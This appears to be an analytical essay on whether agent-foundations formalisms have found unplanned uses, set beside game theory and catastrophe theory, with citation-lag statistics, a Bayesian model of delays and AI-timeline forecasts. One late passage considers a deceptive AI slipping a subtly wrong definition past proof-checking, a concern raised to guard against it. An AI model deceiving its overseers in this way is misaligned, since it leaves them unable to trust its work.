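This argument needs the oracle, because without it the rival would not be among the hypotheses. But an oracle is only one way to learn the repeated bits. Lattimore and his colleagues had found that simply rescaling the original predictor's probabilities so that they add up to one also lets it learn every fixed rule of this sort. They left open whether the rescaled predictor could learn rules involving chance. Kusum settles that question for the oracle version but not for the rescaled one.

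Kusum's problem is further from game theory than the other two, but no further from agent foundations. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor had already combined reflective oracles with Solomonoff's theory in 2015. Kusum did the work on a research fellowship, with Cole Wyeth as one of her two mentors.

### The other formalisms

The same few papers also draw on other ideas from agent foundations, usually without relying on their theorems. Kusum borrows a definition from logical induction that gives forecasts near the edge of a range less than full weight. She uses it to show that her predictor is well calibrated, meaning that things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Garrabrant and his colleagues had proved related results for logical induction, but Kusum's proof relies on the oracle. Her treatment of partial rules follows work by Vanessa Kosoy, who represented an incomplete theory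 of the world as a set of probability distributions and later developed infra-Bayesianism. Kusum takes her question from that idea and uses the oracle to answer it.

Meulemans and his colleagues present their theory partly as a replacement for functional decision theory. Their theory also recommends cooperating with a copy of oneself, but it uses ordinary conditional probabilities and so avoids functional decision theory's unsolved mathematical problem. They treat program-based cooperation as a special case that requires agents to see each other's code. Both earlier ideas influenced the paper as approaches to improve on.

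Functional decision theory has also reached academic philosophy. Soares, one of its inventors, and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein defended it in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. This was a planned use, since the theory was meant to resolve decision problems that philosophers had argued about for decades. Finite factored sets are similarly placed in causal inference. They were designed to infer the order of events from data, so success at that would vindicate them but wouldn't be a surprise.

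| Formalism | Where people have used it | Planned? | Does it do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracles | Grain of truth problem, 2016 and 2025 | Mostly | Yes |
| Reflective oracles | *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025 | Yes | In part, alongside a similar device |
| Reflective oracles | Learning partial rules, Kusum, 2026 | In part | Yes |
| Logical induction | Calibration, Kusum, 2026 | In part | No, it supplies a definition |
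| Incomplete models | Learning partial rules, Kusum, 2026 | Yes | It frames the question |
| Functional decision theory | *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025 | Yes | No, the paper replaces it |
| Program-based cooperation | *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025 | Yes | No, the paper generalizes it |

None of these meets every part of the definition of an unplanned use. Work on the grain of truth has lasted longest, from 2016 to 2025, but its problem is close to the one the oracle was made for. Kusum's problem is more distant, but her paper is too recent for anyone to know whether others will build on it. A generous assessor could still count the grain of truth, since economists posed it for their own reasons, and that would make the lag of reflective oracles one year. A strict assessor would say that, after eleven years, reflective oracles have not yet had an unplanned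 use.

### Deployed AI systems

No computer can run a full reflective oracle, so no deployed system can contain one. The Google theory is linked to current AI only by resemblance. A language model that works as an agent predicts a stream of text containing both its own actions and their results, much as the theory's agents do. Engineers arrived at this design without the theory, and they train such models differently. They adjust a model a little at a time on batches of data, whereas the theory's agents weigh every possible universe against everything they have observed.

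*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that any practical version of its theory would probably lose the grain of truth on which the theorems depend, and that nobody knows whether the benefits would then shrink gradually or disappear. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, which in effect settles in advance how their predictions about each other fit together. Separately built systems would have no such oracle. But companies are deploying large numbers of agents that run on the same underlying model and so are similar to each other. If these agents could use that similarity to coordinate with little communication, as the paper suggests, engineers would have a practical reason to care about the theory.

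Opinions differ within agent foundations on whether current systems are relevant. Alex_Altair wrote that he found it hard to see how experiments would bear on his work, since the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet. An anonymous critic replied that humans and today's AI models do exist, and that both are somewhat intelligent and somewhat like agents. The critic asked why, if a theory of agency doesn't describe either, we should expect it to apply to the first really powerful AI. The critic also quoted Soares, the agenda's co-author, who expects the first minds people build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. Soares also expects such a mind to resolve its internal conflicts over time, so an idealized theory could still be useful. But this suggests that the theory would fit the system best after that process had finished, when it might be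 too late to correct the system's goals.

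## How the delays compare, and which cases are missing

Twelve years after they began, game theory and Kolmogorov complexity had few uses that their creators had not planned, but both later proved useful in other fields. Agent foundations is now twelve years old and has similarly few unplanned uses. Catastrophe theory had far more applications after twelve years, but it soon lost most of those in the social sciences.

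| Theory | First full statement | First attempt in another field | First lasting unplanned use | State at age twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | 1944 | Statistics, by 1954; biology, 1958 | Biology, 1973 | 1956: strong theorems, military work, disappointed social scientists |
| Kolmogorov complexity | 1965 | Barzdin's paper, 1968 | Lower bounds on computing time, 1979 | 1977: a good definition of randomness, few uses elsewhere |
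| Catastrophe theory | 1972 | Stock markets and proteins, 1974 | Physics or ecology, between 1976 and 1986 | 1984: secure in physics, in doubt in the social sciences |
| Agent foundations | 2014, as an agenda | Economics, 2016 | None that clearly qualifies | 2026: several theorems, a few uses close to the planned ones |

The lags depend on how strict the assessor is. A generous assessor could find an unplanned use for all four theories in less than ten years: statistics for game theory, Barzdin's paper for Kolmogorov complexity (after three years), Berry's work on optics for catastrophe theory (after four, even though Thom had started from optics), and the grain of truth problem for reflective oracles (after one). A strict assessor would put the lags at 29 years for game theory and about 14 for both Kolmogorov complexity and catastrophe theory, and would find no such use yet for agent foundations.

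Either standard is defensible, but the same one has to be applied to every theory. A critic who dismisses the grain of truth result because it is too close to the oracle's purpose should probably also dismiss the early work in statistics, which would make game theory look just as unproductive in 1956. A defender who ignores that early work to get a lag of 29 years cannot also count the grain of truth result as a success.

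### How alike are they?

Agent foundations most resembles Kolmogorov complexity in 1977, when that theory had few researchers and they had mostly proved theorems about their own definitions. The main papers in agent foundations also come repeatedly from the same few people, such as Taylor, Hutter and Wyeth.

A small field may take longer to prove fruitful, since twenty researchers need twelve years to do as much work as 240 do in one. But unplanned uses often come from outsiders, such as Maynard Smith and Berry, so the number of outsiders who come across the work may matter more than the number of people producing it.

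That number depends partly on where the work appears. Maynard Smith took his notation from a textbook, while Barzdin's paper apparently never reached the people who could have used it. Agent foundations researchers have published in academic venues, including the *Journal of Philosophy*, but they also put a lot of their work on blogs and forums, where few biologists or economists would look for it. Their work is also harder to borrow, because no computer can run a full reflective oracle, whereas a biologist can fill in a payoff table after reading one chapter. Some uses may therefore be missing because nobody who needed the mathematics saw it or could follow it.

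The comparison is weakest for planned uses. Analysts could try game theory on a duel between aircraft as soon as they had the theorems, and Kolmogorov could tell from a proof whether he had a good definition of randomness. Agent foundations has had some success of Kolmogorov's kind, since the oracle describes agents that predict each other. But its founders wanted to align AI systems more intelligent than people, and no one has yet used the theory to align any deployed system. Economists had been able to try game theory by 1956, although it had disappointed many of them.

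Economists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have all encountered some part of agent foundations. That is more contact with other fields than Kolmogorov complexity had in 1977, but far less than catastrophe theory had within five years, by which time half a dozen fields had taken it up.

Agent foundations consists of at least six formalisms, any of which could have found a use outside the field. The shortage of such uses therefore counts slightly more against the field than it would against a single formalism. But these attempts were not independent, because overlapping groups of people built the formalisms with similar problems in mind.

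### Four early signs

Twelve years after a theory begins, a funder would like to know whether it will last. Independent discovery, strong theorems, success in planned uses and adoption by outsiders all seem like good signs. To be useful, a sign should have distinguished game theory and Kolmogorov complexity from catastrophe theory at that same point.

| Sign | Game theory, 1956 | Kolmogorov complexity, 1977 | Catastrophe theory, 1984 | Agent foundations, 2026 |
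|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | In part | Yes | In part | Little |
| Strong theorems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success in planned uses | Mixed | Yes | Mixed | Little so far |
| Adoption by outsiders | Some | Little | Wide, but falling | Little |

Independent discovery would not have distinguished Kolmogorov complexity or game theory from catastrophe theory. Three people defined Kolmogorov complexity separately, and Fisher found a mixed strategy for a card game without knowing of von Neumann's theorem. But Whitney had also described the fold and the cusp 17 years before Thom's book, and Stommel's 1961 ocean model already contained the same jumps. Independent discovery is good evidence that a pattern is real, and folds do occur in oceans and lakes, but a scientist who already has the equations may not need a general theory to find them. In agent foundations, economists and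 Hutter had each found the grain of truth problem, but not its solution, before the oracle existed.

Strong theorems are no better a guide to whether a theory will prove fruitful. Thom's theorem was deep and took several mathematicians to prove, yet his theory lost the most ground. Maynard Smith needed only the mathematics in one chapter of a textbook, and Paul's proof rests on a fact about incompressible strings that takes a few lines to prove. The theorems of agent foundations show that its researchers are capable mathematicians, which critics seldom deny.

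A funder who judged the three theories only by success in their planned uses would have underrated game theory, probably ranking it last. Economists were still waiting for results from it in 1956, whereas Berry had confirmed predictions from catastrophe theory within four years of Thom's book. The modest practical record of agent foundations is therefore weak evidence about its chances in other fields, though it matters a great deal to anyone paying for alignment.

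Adoption by outsiders would have been the most misleading measure. Catastrophe theory was well ahead of the others at five years, and even at twelve it had been tried in more fields than Kolmogorov complexity had. Citation rates in the first ten years or so are also a poor guide to which papers will end up with the most citations, according to *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (2025), which covers papers based on an archive of space telescope data. Two papers from 1980 reached 80% of their citations decades apart. Papers reporting observations may behave differently from mathematical theories, but there is no obvious reason to expect theories to be easier to predict.

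A narrower test looks more promising, namely whether an outsider has used the theory successfully on a problem where it could have failed. Berry's work in optics passes, but Zeeman's study of Gartree Prison does not. The test works fairly well at separating the applications of catastrophe theory that lasted from those that disappeared. Anyone using it in 1977 would have undervalued Kolmogorov complexity, because there was little successful use to point to except Barzdin's neglected paper. In agent foundations, the solution to the grain of truth problem comes closest to passing, because economists had worked on the problem for years with little success. But the people who solved it were mostly insiders. Three older theories are too few to establish a rule, and it is easy to invent a test that fits them in hindsight.

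### How rare is late recognition?

We cannot estimate how common long delays are from individual histories. Citation researchers have looked for delays in millions of papers, though most of those papers are not about formalisms.

Scientists whose work was being assessed quite often told Anthony van Raan of Leiden University that it was ahead of its time. He called this the "Mendel syndrome", after Gregor Mendel, whose experiments on heredity went unrecognized for 34 years. To find out how often such claims are true, *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) searched about 20 million articles for ones that were ignored for years and then suddenly cited. Of roughly a million articles from 1988, only 48 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 over the next four. By van Raan's formula, articles that receive twice as many citations after the quiet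 years are about 100 times rarer.

His most extreme case was a 1986 paper on supergravity by the physicist L. J. Romans, which no one else cited for ten years. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the effect it described. A colleague then remembered the paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute. Polchinski cited it, and others followed. On this account, Polchinski found the effect independently, so the late citations gave Romans credit but do not show that his paper made the new work possible.

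Van Raan started with neglected papers. In 2003 Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, in *Better late than never?*, followed all of the almost 450,000 papers in a major index for 1980 until 2000, so their sample includes papers that never became highly cited. Only 60 papers, or one in 7,500, had at most one citation in their first three years and later became highly cited. Seven of these were in mathematics. A paper with no citations in its first five years had a 0.3% chance of receiving more than 15 by 2000, compared with 25% for papers in general.

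These figures support the critic, since early neglect was a bad sign. But mathematics was slower than other fields. Of the mathematics papers that were ever cited, about 60% received their first citation within three years, against 76% for all fields. About a third of mathematics papers had no citations by 2000. The study also counts a paper as a failure if its first use came after 21 years, and game theory in biology would have failed by that standard.

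### A score for delay

Both studies needed cut-offs, such as ten years or 50 citations, and different cut-offs would have produced different numbers. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided this with a score that works for any paper. They draw a straight line from the number of citations a paper received in its first year to the number in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they take the shortfall below the line and divide it by that year's citations, or by one if there were none. They then add up the results to get the score.

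Suppose a paper has no citations until the tenth year after publication, when it receives 20. The line rises by two citations a year, so the yearly shortfalls are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, which add up to a score of 90. That is just below the cutoff for the top 0.1% of papers. A paper whose citations climbed steadily from 0 to 20 would score zero.

Ke and colleagues applied the score to more than 22 million papers and found no gap in scores between ordinary papers and extreme ones. They conclude that late recognition is not exceptional, while Glänzel and his co-authors call it the exception in every field. The two findings are compatible because delays vary continuously and the great majority of papers have low scores.

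Mathematics had the fourth-largest share of the highest scores of any subject category. Its ten top papers waited between 37 and 105 years for their citations to take off, with a median of about 80 years. One is Norbert Wiener's "The Homogeneous Chaos" of 1938, whose citations took off in 2001. Engineers now use its methods to work out how uncertain inputs affect a simulation. The score is designed to pick out long delays, so the top ten can't be used to estimate how long a typical useful paper takes, which limits how much they support being patient with agent foundations.

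The high scores are probably not due to chance. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, raised the possibility that papers awaken by chance, since researchers often model citations as a random process. Ke and colleagues tested one version of this idea. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, whereas the real data contained a score of 1,722. Awakenings also tend to involve other fields. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field.

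Longer waits may be normal for unconventional work. *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas*, a conference poster by Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), applied the same score to 733,648 physics papers and counted a paper as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals. About 59% of the most delayed papers were novel, compared with 38% of those recognized at once. But the comparison covers only papers that eventually received attention, so it doesn't show how many novel papers never did.

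### From papers to patents

Patents come closer than citations to measuring practical use. *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Kellogg Insight, 2017) describes a 2017 study in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked nearly 5 million US patents to 32 million journal articles. A link was direct if a patent cited the article, and indirect if the patent connected to it through a chain of citations. Of the articles with at least one citation, 80% had some link to a later patent. The patent came about six years after the article on average when the link was direct, and usually less than 20 years after when it was indirect. Jones concluded that discoveries pay off "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years in the future".

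Of the fields in the study, mathematics was the least often cited directly by patents, though it had many indirect links to them. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) also found that mathematics articles were the least likely of six fields to be cited in a patent, behind physics and well behind genetics. It followed citations over ten years, which it says may be too short.

A couple of decades is a shorter lag than defenders of agent foundations might like, but a chain of citations is a lenient test. An engineer may cite an article that mentions a theorem only in passing, which links the theorem to the patent even if the invention didn't depend on it. When four in five articles have such a link, it is weak evidence of any one article's value. The 20-year figure also leaves out articles with no link at all.

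None of these studies measures unplanned uses of formalisms. They follow individual papers, while a formalism usually spreads through many papers and eventually through textbooks, after which people stop citing the original. Johan Jensen's 1906 paper on convex functions is among the ten mathematics papers with the highest scores, and its citations took off in 2006, although mathematicians had been using the inequality named after him for most of the century in between. The scores also cover useful work that isn't a formalism, such as the 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide, which has the second-highest score in all of science. Citation counts don't show whether the author planned a use or whether the later work depended on the cited paper. Patent databases would largely miss scientific uses such as explaining why stags hold back in fights.

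### One hundred formalisms

Suppose mathematicians proposed 100 formalisms in the same year. Ten of them eventually had a lasting unplanned use, after 2, 5, 9, 14, 18, 23, 29, 40, 70 and 150 years, and the other ninety never did. A historian who collects the successes will correctly report that seven of the ten still had no such use after twelve years. The defender's first premise, that fruitful formalisms have often gone decades without an unplanned use, is therefore true in this example.

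But a funder in year twelve sees 97 formalisms without an unplanned use, and only seven of them, about 7%, will ever have one. If mathematicians had proposed just 20 formalisms, with the same ten successes and the same ten lags, the funder would see 17 without an unplanned use, and seven of those, about 41%, would eventually have one. The historian's list would be the same in both cases because it includes only the successes.

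In a well-known remark of the historian's kind, posted by wist@diasp.org, von Neumann put the wait between a mathematical discovery and its use at "anything from thirty to a hundred years", and sometimes more. His estimate may well be right, but it covers only mathematics that becomes useful, so it gives no reason to think that a particular theory will.

The same difficulty affects game theory and Kolmogorov complexity, which are well known largely because they succeeded. Catastrophe theory is a useful addition, but its decline is unusually well known for a failure. A typical failure is probably a formalism that a few people developed in a handful of papers and then abandoned, and that nobody bothered to critique. Such cases are hard to find because nobody has much reason to write about them.

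A different distortion makes lags look too short. If the 100 formalisms dated from 1996, a survey in 2026 would find only the seven successes that came within 30 years, and their average lag would be about 14 years, compared with 36 for all ten. Recent theories that will succeed slowly still look like failures, so a collection of recent cases will understate how long mathematics takes to become useful.

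Studies of late recognition show signs of this problem. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* reports average sleeps of 16.0 to 27.9 years across five sets of papers, about half the period covered by the data. These averages may partly reflect how long the researchers could watch. Ke and colleagues recognized that young papers cannot yet have slept for long, and found that their results barely changed when they kept only papers whose citations had clearly fallen from a peak. That check cannot rule out the problem, because a paper cited twice in its first year and never since has fallen from a peak and could still awaken decades later.

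The two distortions bias the estimate in opposite directions, but we have no reason to expect them to cancel out. Famous stories make success look too common and may favour long waits, while recent samples leave out waits that haven't ended. A better estimate would need a list of formalisms chosen without regard to their later success, such as every new theory in a set of mathematics journals for one year. Glänzel and his co-authors did this for papers, but for theories someone would have to read the later work on each one to judge whether it had a real unplanned use. A list from 1965 could reveal lags of up to 61 years, but it would describe a time when new theories spread through printed journals, and lags may have shortened since then.

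## What twelve years without clear fruit do to the odds

Twelve years without a clear unplanned use should lower anyone's confidence in agent foundations, though usually by less than critics suggest. If someone initially gave the theory a 30% chance of ever proving fruitful, and thought half of all fruitful theories take more than 30 years to show it, their estimate should now be about 25%. But on the same assumptions, the chance of such a use appearing in the next three years is only 1.6%, and some forecasters expect AI systems to overtake human AI researchers before then.

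### From a count to a formula

In the invented example, ten of the 100 formalisms eventually have a lasting unplanned use, three of them by year twelve. Of the 97 still without one at that point, seven have one later, so the chance for any one of the 97 is 7/97, or about 7%.

The same reasoning works for any theory, given two numbers. Let p be the chance that a theory will ever be fruitful, judged before it has any record. Let S(t) be the share of fruitful theories that still have no unplanned use at age t. In the example, p is 0.1 and S(12) is 0.7.

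A theory with no use at age t is either fruitful but slow, which has probability p × S(t), or it will never be fruitful, which has probability 1 − p. The chance that it is fruitful is the first of these divided by their sum:

pS(t) / (pS(t) + 1 − p)

The simplest way to get a value for S(t) is to assume that a fruitful theory that is still unused has the same chance each year of being used for the first time. Statisticians call such lags exponential. If the median lag is m years, then S(t) is 2^(−t/m), so half of the fruitful theories are still unused after m years and a quarter after 2m. With a median of 30 years, S(12) is 2^(−0.4), or 0.758. For p = 0.3, the formula gives 0.227 / (0.227 + 0.7), which is 0.245.

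| Chance at the start | After 12 years, median lag 30 | After 12 years, median lag 10 | After 12 years, median lag 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| 50% | 43% | 30% | 16% |
| 80% | 75% | 64% | 43% |

The calculation is simpler in odds, because years without clear fruit multiply the starting odds by S(t). A chance of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. For twelve such years to bring that down to 1%, the median lag would have to be about 2.2 years. A critic could get close to that median by counting uses generously, for example by counting Barzdin's neglected paper, which came three years after Kolmogorov's. But by the same standard, reflective oracles found a use in economics after one year, so the twelve years would not have been fruitless.

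Most of the disagreement about agent foundations is probably about p, the starting probability that it will ever prove fruitful. If the median lag is 30 years, twelve years without clear fruit lower a 10% estimate to 8% and a 50% estimate to 43%, so the two estimates still differ by a factor of five. Nobody has an unselected list of formalisms from which to work out what p usually is, so the 30% used here is only an illustration.

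The formula also applies to each formalism separately. Finite factored sets are only five years old, so with p = 0.3 and a 30-year median, their chance of proving fruitful has fallen from 30% to 28%.

### If some years count for more than others

Assuming a constant yearly chance is convenient but not obviously right. A new theory may find uses slowly at first because nobody has written a textbook on it yet. Luce and Raiffa's textbook on game theory appeared thirteen years after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. But a theory's chances may also decline with age, as people lose interest and stop teaching it.

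Both possibilities fit a more general formula, S(t) = 2^(−(t/m)^k), which keeps the median at m for any k. Among theories still waiting, the yearly chance of proving fruitful rises with age if k is 2 and falls if k is ½. With p = 0.3 and a 30-year median, the chance that a theory will ever prove fruitful, after twelve years without doing so, is 28% for k = 2 and 22% for k = ½, compared with 25% for a constant yearly chance. The shape therefore matters much less than the median or the starting chance.

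Suppose someone is unsure about the median lag and thinks that 5, 10 and 30 years are equally likely. The average S(12) is then 0.46, and twelve years without fruit lower a 30% chance of success to 16%. If the theory does prove fruitful, it is probably one of the slow ones, so the weight on the 30-year median rises from 33% to 55%. Each further year without fruit makes success less likely and the expected date of any success later.

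### Uses that nearly count

Agent foundations may already have borne some fruit. Reflective oracles solved the grain of truth problem, which economists had posed independently of the field, and a team mostly from Google built on them. One way to account for this is to assign a probability that the theory has already succeeded. If the work on the grain of truth has a one-in-ten chance of counting as an unplanned use, the chance that the field is fruitful is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.245, or about 32%.

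Near uses might also be a sign of better ones to come. If, say, 60% of slow but fruitful theories have such uses by age twelve, and 30% of barren theories do, then having them would double the odds that a theory will prove fruitful. With a 30-year median the chance would rise from 25% to 39%, and with a 10-year median from 16% to 27%.

But if barren theories produce near uses just as often, the odds don't change. There is some reason to think the factor is closer to one than to two, because researchers readily apply their own formalisms to neighbouring problems, as insiders did with the grain-of-truth problem. Catastrophe theory had many more outside uses at the same age and lost a large part of them. The Google paper is better evidence, since most of its authors had no earlier stake in the oracle.

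### The chance of success before a deadline

Someone who values mathematics for its own sake may be content to know that a theory has a 25% chance of proving fruitful eventually. Someone who wants help with aligning AI needs it by a certain date. The share of fruitful theories whose first use comes between ages t and t + h is S(t) − S(t + h), so the chance of a use within the next h years is:

p(S(t) − S(t + h)) / (pS(t) + 1 − p)

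For p = 0.3 and a 30-year median, S(12) is 0.758 and S(15) is 0.707. The chance of a use within the next three years is therefore 0.3 × 0.051 / 0.927, or 1.6%.

| Median lag | Chance of ever being fruitful | Chance of a use within 3 years | Chance of a use within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% | 2.6% | 7% |
| 10 years | 16% | 3.0% | 14% |
| 30 years | 25% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 100 years | 28% | 0.6% | 5% |

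Appealing to long lags therefore protects a theory's eventual prospects but implies that it is unlikely to prove fruitful soon. If fruitful theories typically take a century, twelve years without clear fruit barely lower the odds that a theory will eventually prove fruitful, but it will hardly ever do so in the next three years. If the median lag is five years, a fruitful theory would probably have found a use already. The three-year chance is highest, at about 3%, when the median is eight or nine years. It also stays low when the shape of the lag distribution changes. With a 30-year median, the three-year chance is 1.1% for k = ½ and 1.7% for k = 2, although the thirty-year chance ranges from 7% to 20%.

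These figures describe unplanned uses, but the founders of agent foundations had a specific use in mind. An unplanned use in biology in 2029 would show that the mathematics was good without making any AI system safer. The formula also works for the planned use if p and S(t) describe that use, but the inputs may differ. Planned uses often come sooner, as the military work on game theory did, because people look for them from the start, so twelve years without a planned use lower its odds more than twelve years without an unplanned use lower the odds of an unplanned one.

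### Which clock?

So far we have counted calendar years, regardless of how many people were working on the theory or had heard of it. That is a strange way to measure a small field. The obvious alternative is to count researcher-years, which suits a theory that is still unfinished. Eighteenth-century insurers could not have used the law of large numbers before Bernoulli proved it, and the proof might have come earlier if more mathematicians had worked on it.

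Once the useful part exists, though, more work by insiders may do little. Maynard Smith and Paul each used very little of the mathematics. Both theories still needed someone who had a problem of their own and knew enough to try the theory on it. For this stage a better unit is the outsider-year, a year in which one person outside the field understands the theory while working on something else.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of all fruitful theories find a use within 3,000 outsider-years. If 20 outsiders have understood agent foundations well enough to apply it throughout its twelve years, the total is 240 outsider-years, and S is 2^(−240/3000), or 0.946. A starting chance of 30% would then fall only to 29%. With 500 outsiders, it would fall to 10%.

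If we measure time in outsider-years (the number of outsiders who know the theory multiplied by years), the field's record counts little against it, but there is also no case for simply waiting. With 20 outsiders, another three years would add 60 outsider-years and give a 0.4% chance of a use, and even thirty years would give less than 4%. If 500 people learned the theory, three years would give about 8%. On these assumptions, a good textbook that reached that many people would improve the odds more than decades of waiting.

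This clock is hard to read because nobody records how many biologists or economists could use a reflective oracle. A defender could also choose whichever clock makes the theory look youngest. Some people presumably looked at agent foundations, saw nothing they could use and left, so the number of outsiders is not just bad luck. Each of those people was a brief trial that failed. It is probably fairest to treat the field as younger than twelve calendar years suggest, but not as young as its small number of expert readers would imply.

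### How much time is left

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published one of the shortest recent estimates in November 2026. It was responding to a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress at the company by a factor of 1.7.

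All of the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. That is roughly when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations, which rely on measures such as staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median date of February 2027.

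Their forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario. At that rate, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. In spring, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had barely changed. Even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts then gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred three months later. After an error this large, their new forecasts could also be wrong, in either direction.

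Other readers of the METR report reached somewhat different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than this, or if it fails when things take longer.

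Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more basic objection that METR studied how far AI speeds up AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt a later step, from automated AI research to AI that is superhuman at everything else. The METR report has no evidence about that later step, which may require data from fields where progress is hard to measure.

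Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. Anthropic employees had reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. He had earlier used a figure of 7 to explain METR's findings, but he worked out that a company whose researchers were 7 times faster would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, which he calculates implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. He suspects that Anthropic's extra computing power for experiments explains roughly as much of the acceleration as AI labour does.

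The prominent forecast that puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) furthest in the future comes from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median date as 2050. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AI forecasts (Lee, 2026), reports that the panel's definition requires AGI to outperform the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be well after the technology arrives.

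The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's report. Its superforecasters may also be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, though AI experts had too. That is a reason to give 2050 less weight, but we can't tell from 18 months of forecasts who will be right about the next 24 years.

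The deadline formula turns these dates into chances. The figures below again assume p = 0.3 and a 30-year median lag.

| Deadline | Years left | Chance of a first use by then |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 | 0.6% |
| End of 2028 | 2 | 1.1% |
| End of 2036 | 10 | 5% |
| End of 2050 | 24 | 10% |

Someone unsure of the deadline can average over the possible dates. With a 50% chance of a deadline at the end of 2028, and 25% each for 2036 and 2050, the chance of a use before the deadline is 0.5 × 1.1% + 0.25 × 5.1% + 0.25 × 10.4%, or about 4.4%. Nearly nine tenths of that comes from the two later dates. Someone who thinks short timelines are likely can therefore still see some value in agent foundations, but almost all of it depends on the short timelines being wrong or on people slowing AI development. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for such a pause.

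### Could AI labour shorten the wait?

Past lags depended on how fast people could work, but AI systems now do a good deal of mathematics, including proving major theorems. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems as a test, and Google's Aletheia system solved six within a week, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). If AI also sped up the development of theories, a theory could progress as far in three years as it would once have done in many more.

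Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses 207,000 research sessions to explore how much AI could accelerate research. According to a Chinese news account, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), it found that output would about double in statistics and computer science, and would increase sixteenfold if AI automated the whole process. These figures give a useful range, though neither measures work on agent theory. If work went twice as fast, three years would count as six, and the chance of a use in that time would rise from 1.6% to 3.2%. If it went sixteen times as fast, three years would count as 48, and the chance would be 16%. The chance could never exceed 25%, because faster work on a barren theory would only show sooner that it is barren.

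AI labour may also bring the deadline closer. If the deadline is three years away at the old pace of AI progress, and AI makes that progress 1.7 times as fast, the deadline is less than 22 months away. If AI also doubles the pace of theory, those months equal about three and a half years of theory work at the old pace, and the chance of a use rises only from 1.6% to 1.9%. Agent foundations would gain much only if AI sped up this kind of theory far more than it sped up AI research in general.

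A speed-up also has to apply to the slow part of the process to shorten the lag much. If researchers spend half of a lag proving theorems and half finding the right problem, proving the theorems 16 times faster still leaves more than half of the lag. In the game theory case, faster proofs would have saved almost no time, because the mathematics was in print about two decades before a biologist asked the right question.

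Data on current research also suggest that as AI makes analysis and writing easier, the bottlenecks move to physical experiments and validation. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models with a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking AI output. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu told the newsletter writer Annelies Gamble that tasks AI may not yet do well are still holding discovery back.

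Agent foundations doesn't need the laboratory work that slows biology. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, whether a person or an AI wrote it. This partly answers the worry in MIRI's 2014 agenda about leaving such work to AI systems that might deceive people, because a sound proof checker would reject any supposed proof of a false theorem. But a deceptive system could still propose a subtly wrong definition, and a proof checker can't verify that a definition captures what people mean by agency or trust.

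The field has open problems of both sorts. Kusum left open whether the rescaled version of Solomonoff's predictor can learn partial rules involving chance. That question is precise, and an AI system could plausibly settle it soon. Functional decision theory, by contrast, still lacks a central definition, which someone has to supply before there is a theorem to prove.

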